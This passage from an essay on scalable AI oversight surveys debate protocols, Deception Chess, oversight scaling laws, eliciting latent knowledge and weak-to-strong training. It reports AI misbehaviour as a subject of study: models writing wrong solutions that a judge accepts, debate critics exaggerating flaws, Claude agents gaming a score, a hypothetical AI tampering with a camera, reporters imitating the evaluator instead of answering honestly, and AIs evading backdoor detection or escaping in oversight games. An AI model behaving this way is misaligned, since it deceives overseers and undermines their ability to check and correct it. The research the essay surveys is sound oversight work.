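The direction is +1 if she said "too low" and −1 if she said "too high". The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice makes ten subclaims, of which one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a probability of 0.9. If Alice says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" does no better. But if all ten subclaims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time by saying "too low". Bob therefore loses by doubting an argument that Alice can support, but on average loses nothing by doubting one whose error neither of them can find.

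In a longer debate, Alice breaks the chosen subclaim down further, and only the last round reaches the judge. In each earlier round, the protocol compares Bob's new probabilities with his earlier one, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicts which way he was inconsistent. The stakes rise each round, so Bob can't make up for a false estimate by correcting it later.

An honest Alice is sure to come out ahead only under two assumptions. She must be able to answer every subquestion correctly herself, and her argument must be stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

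probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found that it works, and two thirds of them did. Overturning a quarter of the favourable studies would remove the majority, so ρ is 4. In a proof with 1,000 necessary steps, ρ is 1,000, so a doubt of 0.1 per cent about each step could undermine the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use their protocol for the rest.

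The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. This makes the method safer but less useful, because a system might produce the right answer without a stable argument for it. The guarantee also applies to average rewards in training, so the judge can still be wrong about any particular question.

Bob's task may be harder than the theory suggests. The paper shows that he needs only moderately more computing power than Alice, but the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob using the correct answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training would find one. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed an error in how the first version of the main theorem defined stability.

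In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou were the first to train language models to play the whole debate game, using questions about long texts. They matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives.

### Dishonest advice at the chessboard

A chess player can test whether honest advice wins out over deceptive advice, without training any AI models. In *Deception Chess*, a series of games organised by members of the online forum LessWrong, a weaker player faces a stronger opponent with the help of three advisers who are stronger still. One adviser is honest, and the other two secretly want the player to lose. In the first game the opponent was Komodo 12, a program on Chess.com, and in the second it was a weaker version officially rated 1400.

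One of the dishonest advisers recalled suggesting a king move that the player and both other advisers immediately called terrible. The adviser kept defending it, because an honest adviser would not have given in without seeing a concrete line that refuted the move. The player could not safely settle such disputes by vote, since most of the advisers were lying. The player needed to see a refutation and be able to follow it, as the judge does in a debate.

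These games illustrate the difficulty but barely measure how large it is. To find out how much the advice helped or hurt, the same players would also have to play many games against the same programs with no advisers, and many with only honest advisers.

### People and weaker models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people that tested whether debate could correct mistaken beliefs about science and technology. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement on a little-known subject, such as the history of supersonic airliners. In the main experiment, the judge then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI adviser argued for one of the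 answers, which could be the wrong one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

The judges who read debates were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss. They had also started well below 50 per cent accuracy, so they could have risen to about 50 per cent without learning anything, by losing confidence in their first answers and guessing. The group with the single adviser started near 50 per cent, so guessing would have barely changed its accuracy. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

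Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9, though the drop may be due to chance. When copies of the same model deliberated as a panel, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

The judge's ability seems to explain some of this variation. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested debate on code, logic and mathematics in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026). They found that it did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Carro and colleagues also cite work by Elasky's team which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. A judge therefore has to be good enough to follow the argument, but gains little from it if they are already as good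 as the debaters.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate for training, its original purpose. One model at Google DeepMind learned both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In a comparison run where the judge saw only the solution, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3 per cent, so debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that result and the peak without a critic.

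The stability matters more than the two-point gain. When nobody has the correct answers, trainers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

However, the result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In earlier runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was correct. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title that even with the limit, the critic used bold type and capital letters and described ordinary solutions as catastrophically flawed. They worry that the limit may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error.

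The method also gives people a smaller role than the original proposal did. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, a single task may run to millions of words or word fragments, far too much for people to judge quickly. They expect people to design the rules of the debate and audit the results while an AI model judges. People would then check a sample of the judge's decisions more slowly, and that sample might not include an error the judge makes only rarely.

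### Widening the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the overseen system becomes more capable than the overseer. They had language models of different strengths play four games against one another and gave each model separate Elo ratings as overseer and as opponent. They compared these ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table shows their estimates of how often the overseer would succeed against a system rated 400 points higher in general ability.

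| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot harmful behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest figure in the table, but a judge who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the figure is not good evidence that a judge can oversee much stronger debaters. The trends are more encouraging. On one set of questions, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers gained more than stronger overseers did, but mainly because their backdoors worked more often. The backdoors that worked were no harder to spot when they came from stronger models.

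The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller gaps make each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed:

overall success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each of four oversight stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time. Engels and colleagues find that more stages help when overseers improve faster with general ability than their opponents do. A single stage is usually best when the opponent has the advantage even against an equally capable overseer.

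These experiments test a harder situation than the first view describes. The overseers were less capable than their opponents, while a person checking a system that is merely fast would be equally capable but slower. That person could spend a week on one suspicious step, which none of the models in these games could do. But extra time helps only if the checker knows which step to examine, and in an obfuscated argument neither debater can identify that step.

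## Oversight when the steps cannot be followed

Spending a week on one suspicious step helps only if the checker can understand it. Debate and amplification both rely on reducing a problem to small questions that a person can decide. Neither works if every small question depends on a concept the person lacks, or if the answer is right for thousands of unrelated reasons. An overseer can still judge the outcome, have a computer prove something about the result, learn the missing concept, or try to get the truth from the system itself.

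Suppose a system designs a cholesterol-lowering protein drug based on a surface property that biologists have no name for. Blood tests show the benefit within six weeks. But in one of every 2,000 patients, the drug gradually causes the immune system to attack one of the patient's own proteins, and symptoms appear after about eight years. The overseers deciding whether to approve the drug can measure its benefit but don't know about the harm.

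### Judging by outcomes

People can see that AlphaZero wins without understanding how it plays. One commenter on an Asimov Press essay points out that this works because chess has fixed rules and an agreed goal, whereas a scientific claim beyond human understanding may have no test that people can recognise. Another commenter is less worried, because checking a claim is often much easier than coming up with it.

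The claim about cholesterol is easy to check. The answer comes within weeks, other laboratories can repeat the measurement, and a patient who doesn't respond can stop taking the drug. The harm is much harder to observe. If a drug harms a fraction r of patients, the chance that a trial of n patients includes no case is

(1 − r)ⁿ

With r = 1/2,000, the chance that a trial of 3,000 patients shows no cases of the illness is about 22 per cent. With 6,000 patients it falls to 5 per cent, but only if the trial runs for more than eight years. A two-year trial would show no cases, however many patients it had. If regulators approved the drug after two years and a million people took it, about 500 would eventually fall ill, and stopping the drug might not help them by then.

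The system's track record is weak evidence about this kind of harm. If its last 200 designs have all worked but the oldest has been in use for only three years, the record doesn't show what happens in the eighth year. Similarly, KataGo's years of wins against strong players didn't show how it would handle a loop of stones, because no one had yet tried to trap it that way.

Overseers could give the drug to a few thousand volunteers and wait ten years. This limits the damage, but everyone else goes without the benefit in the meantime. A trial also fails for anything it can't contain, such as an engineered microbe that spreads.

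### Proving that a design meets a specification

A computer can check a proof whether or not anyone understands it, as Lean did in November 2026 with Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even results with no short explanation can be checked. Programs have verified chess endgame tables in which experts find no pattern. But the statement being proved has to be precise, which is possible in these cases because checkmate and the zeros of the zeta function have exact definitions.

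The overseers would like a proof that the drug causes no serious illness in any patient for 20 years. To state this formally, someone would have to define "serious illness" and write a mathematical model of the human body, including the immune system. A proof about the model would apply to patients only as far as the model was accurate.

Narrower statements are easy to prove. A drug with 150 amino acids contains 143 overlapping runs of eight, and a computer can quickly confirm that none occurs in any known human protein. This rules out one way for the immune system to confuse the drug with the body's own proteins. However, antibodies often recognise a patch of surface where folding has brought together distant parts of the chain, so the drug could pass this test and still resemble a human protein in one of these patches.

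Formal verification suits the parts of the work that people can define completely, such as whether the DNA sent to the factory codes for the approved protein. It doesn't help with dangers that nobody has a concept for, because nobody can specify them.

### Teaching the overseer

If the overseers lack a concept, the system might teach it to them. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose long conversations in which a language model helps a person understand the model, while tracking what the person knows and where they are confused. In one of their examples, a version of AlphaZero that can talk finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It then introduces a new idea called "super_chess_37" and sets puzzles just beyond the player's ability. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's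 concepts had only its solutions to learn from and could not ask it questions.

The paper is a proposal with hypothetical examples and no experiments. Kim and colleagues expect the method to be hard to evaluate, because the person's replies are part of it and no two conversations will be the same. The method also depends on a cooperative model. They think direct inspection of a model's workings may be more suitable for high-stakes uses or models that might deceive. They also suggest combining the two by questioning a model while altering its internal activity, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with the effects the researchers observe.

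In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need many new words for machi​nes' concepts, such as "super_chess_37". They accept that it may always be possible to describe such a concept at length in ordinary language, but think the description would be too cumbersome to reuse, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. They also think a new word protects against wishful interpretation. When researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, the familiar label made it easy to forget that the model's concept of sentiment might differ from the human one.

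Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and adjusts only the numbers that represent that word. Each training example pairs a response that shows the concept with one that doesn't. In one experiment, they used answers that Google's Gemma model had rated highly to train a word meaning "good" by Gemma's standards. When they asked for answers that were extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma rated them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite.

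Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested words for seven simple concepts and then asked Gemma what each word meant. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured its effect:

share of gap closed = (score − usual score) / (score of training examples − usual score)

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
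|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions usually worked almost as well as the words themselves, although another model had to compile them from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire. But a description that works on a model can still mislead a person. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for its word for single-sentence answers, though no English speaker would guess that "lack" means "brief". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and also shortened the answers of a different model, Gemini.

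People already understood all seven concepts, so these results mainly show that people can give a model a word for something they know. The closest to a machine's concept was a word for answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67 per cent of the time with this word and 28 per cent of the time with five examples instead. Nobody tested whether a person could learn to recognise these answers.

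For the drug, biologists could study 100 proteins that have the unnamed surface property and 100 that don't, then try to classify new ones. If they succeeded, they would have learned the system's concept, but not whether the property is dangerous. The grandmasters had good reason to trust AlphaZero's examples because AlphaZero wins. A system that labels a surface "harmful after eight years" has no comparable record unless someone has followed patients for that long.

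### Asking the system what it knows

The system may already predict the harm, in which case the overseers need only an honest answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond to explain why honest answers are hard to get. The AI predicts what a security camera will show after each possible series of actions, then carries out the series whose predicted video looks best to people. Those actions might include replacing the diamond with a fake or tampering with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have some internal record of the tampering. The researchers would therefore like to train an extra part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

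They can train the reporter only on cases where people know the answer, and two very different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator looks up the diamond in the AI's own model of the world. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters most.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the main obstacle as learning to map the AI's model of the world to a person's. If the AI has something like the concept of a diamond, the translation is short. If it instead records what is at each point in space, the translator has to search all the points and work out which are inside the vault. The translation can get longer as the AI's model grows and its concepts move away from human ones, but a human simulator needs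 only a model of how people reason, which stays the same size. Training that favours simple reporters could therefore select the simulator, and Christiano and colleagues describe similar problems with favouring fast reporters. They worry most about messy mismatches, where the AI's way of describing the world is neither more detailed nor more abstract than ours and may have no short explanation.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) shows that honesty is hard to guarantee even when people and the AI divide the world into the same variables. Its theorem covers training that judges only the AI's answers and has no preference among equally capable systems. Such training can produce a system that imitates its evaluator, even if every evaluation during training was correct, as long as the evaluator would make mistakes outside training. If the evaluator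 makes mistakes in training that the AI can learn to predict, every fully capable system will be an imitator. The first result doesn't establish how likely imitation is, and it doesn't rule out methods that use evidence from inside the system to favour honest reporters.

Biologists could train a reporter for the drug system on older drugs with well-known long-term effects. A direct translator and a human simulator would answer equally well about those drugs. Asked about the new drug, the direct translator would report the predicted immune damage, while the human simulator would report what biologists would conclude from two years of excellent blood tests.

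### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Whether a model imitates its supervisor or uses its own knowledge is partly a question for experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models in place of human overseers. A small model labelled examples, a much larger one trained on those labels, mistakes included, and a second copy of the larger one trained on the correct answers to show what was possible. They measured

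performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the copy trained on correct answers 80, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap between the supervisor and the copy. A student that imitated the supervisor perfectly would score 60 and recover none of it.

Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor, the largest student recovered about 25 per cent of the gap, or nearly 80 per cent when training also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. But when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10 per cent.

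In the chess task, the models had to give the first move of a puzzle from Lichess. Students recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when the supervisor was only slightly smaller, and almost nothing with the smallest supervisors. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share of the gap, whereas on the language tasks they recovered a larger one. Results improved when models of intermediate size were used in sequence, each labelling puzzles for the next. The method suits an overseer who is slightly behind a system better than one who is far behind.

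Burns and colleagues give two reasons why real oversight could be harder than in their experiments. Their models had learned from human writing, so people had already demonstrated the abilities the researchers were trying to bring out, and superhuman knowledge may be harder to bring out. A future model may also copy human mistakes more easily than the student models copied the mistakes of small models. Both reasons apply most strongly to new concepts.

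Later methods do much better on the same kind of test. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to use the supervisor's internal activity to judge whether each of the supervisor's labels was correct, and kept only the most trusted labels. For chess puzzles, 95 per cent of these labels were correct. Across general knowledge, mathematics and chess, students trained on the trusted labels roughly matched students trained on correct answers. In one case, the supervisor solved only 4.3 per cent of problems from a mathematics competition, but the student trained on its trusted labels improved from 10.9 to 22.0 per cent. Training on correct answers gave 22.9 per cent. The small network needs examples with known answers to learn from. These can be easier problems of the same type, but the network works less well when the type of task changes.

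AI agents have made even faster progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23 per cent of the gap between two small models in seven days. After five more days, a team of Claude agents had recovered 97 per cent, for about $18,000. Anthropic says in a technical post that the agents also gamed the score in ways nobody had anticipated. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production. The agents could improve so quickly because the researchers had the correct answers and could score every attempt, which overseers of superhuman work can't do.

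Some warning signs may be visible without knowing the correct answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) found that models whose training reward levels off quickly tend to be memorising, while the reward keeps rising for longer in models that learn something general.

If biologists gave the drug system designs labelled safe or unsafe, it might use its better knowledge to correct their random mistakes. But their ignorance of late harm would cause systematic mistakes, because they would label every drug with good early results and no known danger as safe. A capable system could easily learn that rule.

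### Understanding only what bears on safety

Overseers may not need most of what a system knows. Biologists could approve the drug without learning why it works so well, provided they could find out whether it will make people ill. Christiano and colleagues similarly want answers only to questions that already mean something to people, and they don't require the AI to explain its new concepts. They think there is a good chance this is enough for safety, because "alive" and "healthy" are familiar ideas, and if it becomes unclear whether these words still apply to people, something has already gone wrong.

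This greatly reduces what the overseers have to learn, but they still have to know what to ask. A list of known dangers would leave out the new immune reaction, as would a formal specification. "Will this drug make patients ill within 20 years?" covers the reaction without naming it. But nobody can check the answer to that broader question for years, so the overseers depend entirely on the reporter's honesty. Asking only one question doesn't ensure that honesty, because the translation for even a single human concept can be long enough that training tends to produce the human simulator instead.

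An honest answer might also miss some harms. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who breathe slightly altered air and slowly lose their judgement, without anything looking wrong at any point. A drug that made patients a little more reckless each year could do the same, and a system could truthfully report that they were healthy. For such cases, the researchers suggest keeping people in conditions close to those they are adapted to. For drugs, the obvious version of this rule is to prefer proteins that resemble the body's own. This could backfire here, because the resemblance causes the harmful immune reaction.

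Researchers could test the narrow approach on drugs whose harms came to light long after approval, along with similar drugs that proved safe. They would train a system only on data from before anyone knew which drugs were harmful, then have both the system and experts with the same early data predict which ones would make people ill. A human simulator should do no better than the experts. If the system clearly did better, its answers would have to come from knowledge the experts lacked, at least for the kinds of harm that people eventually learned to recognise.
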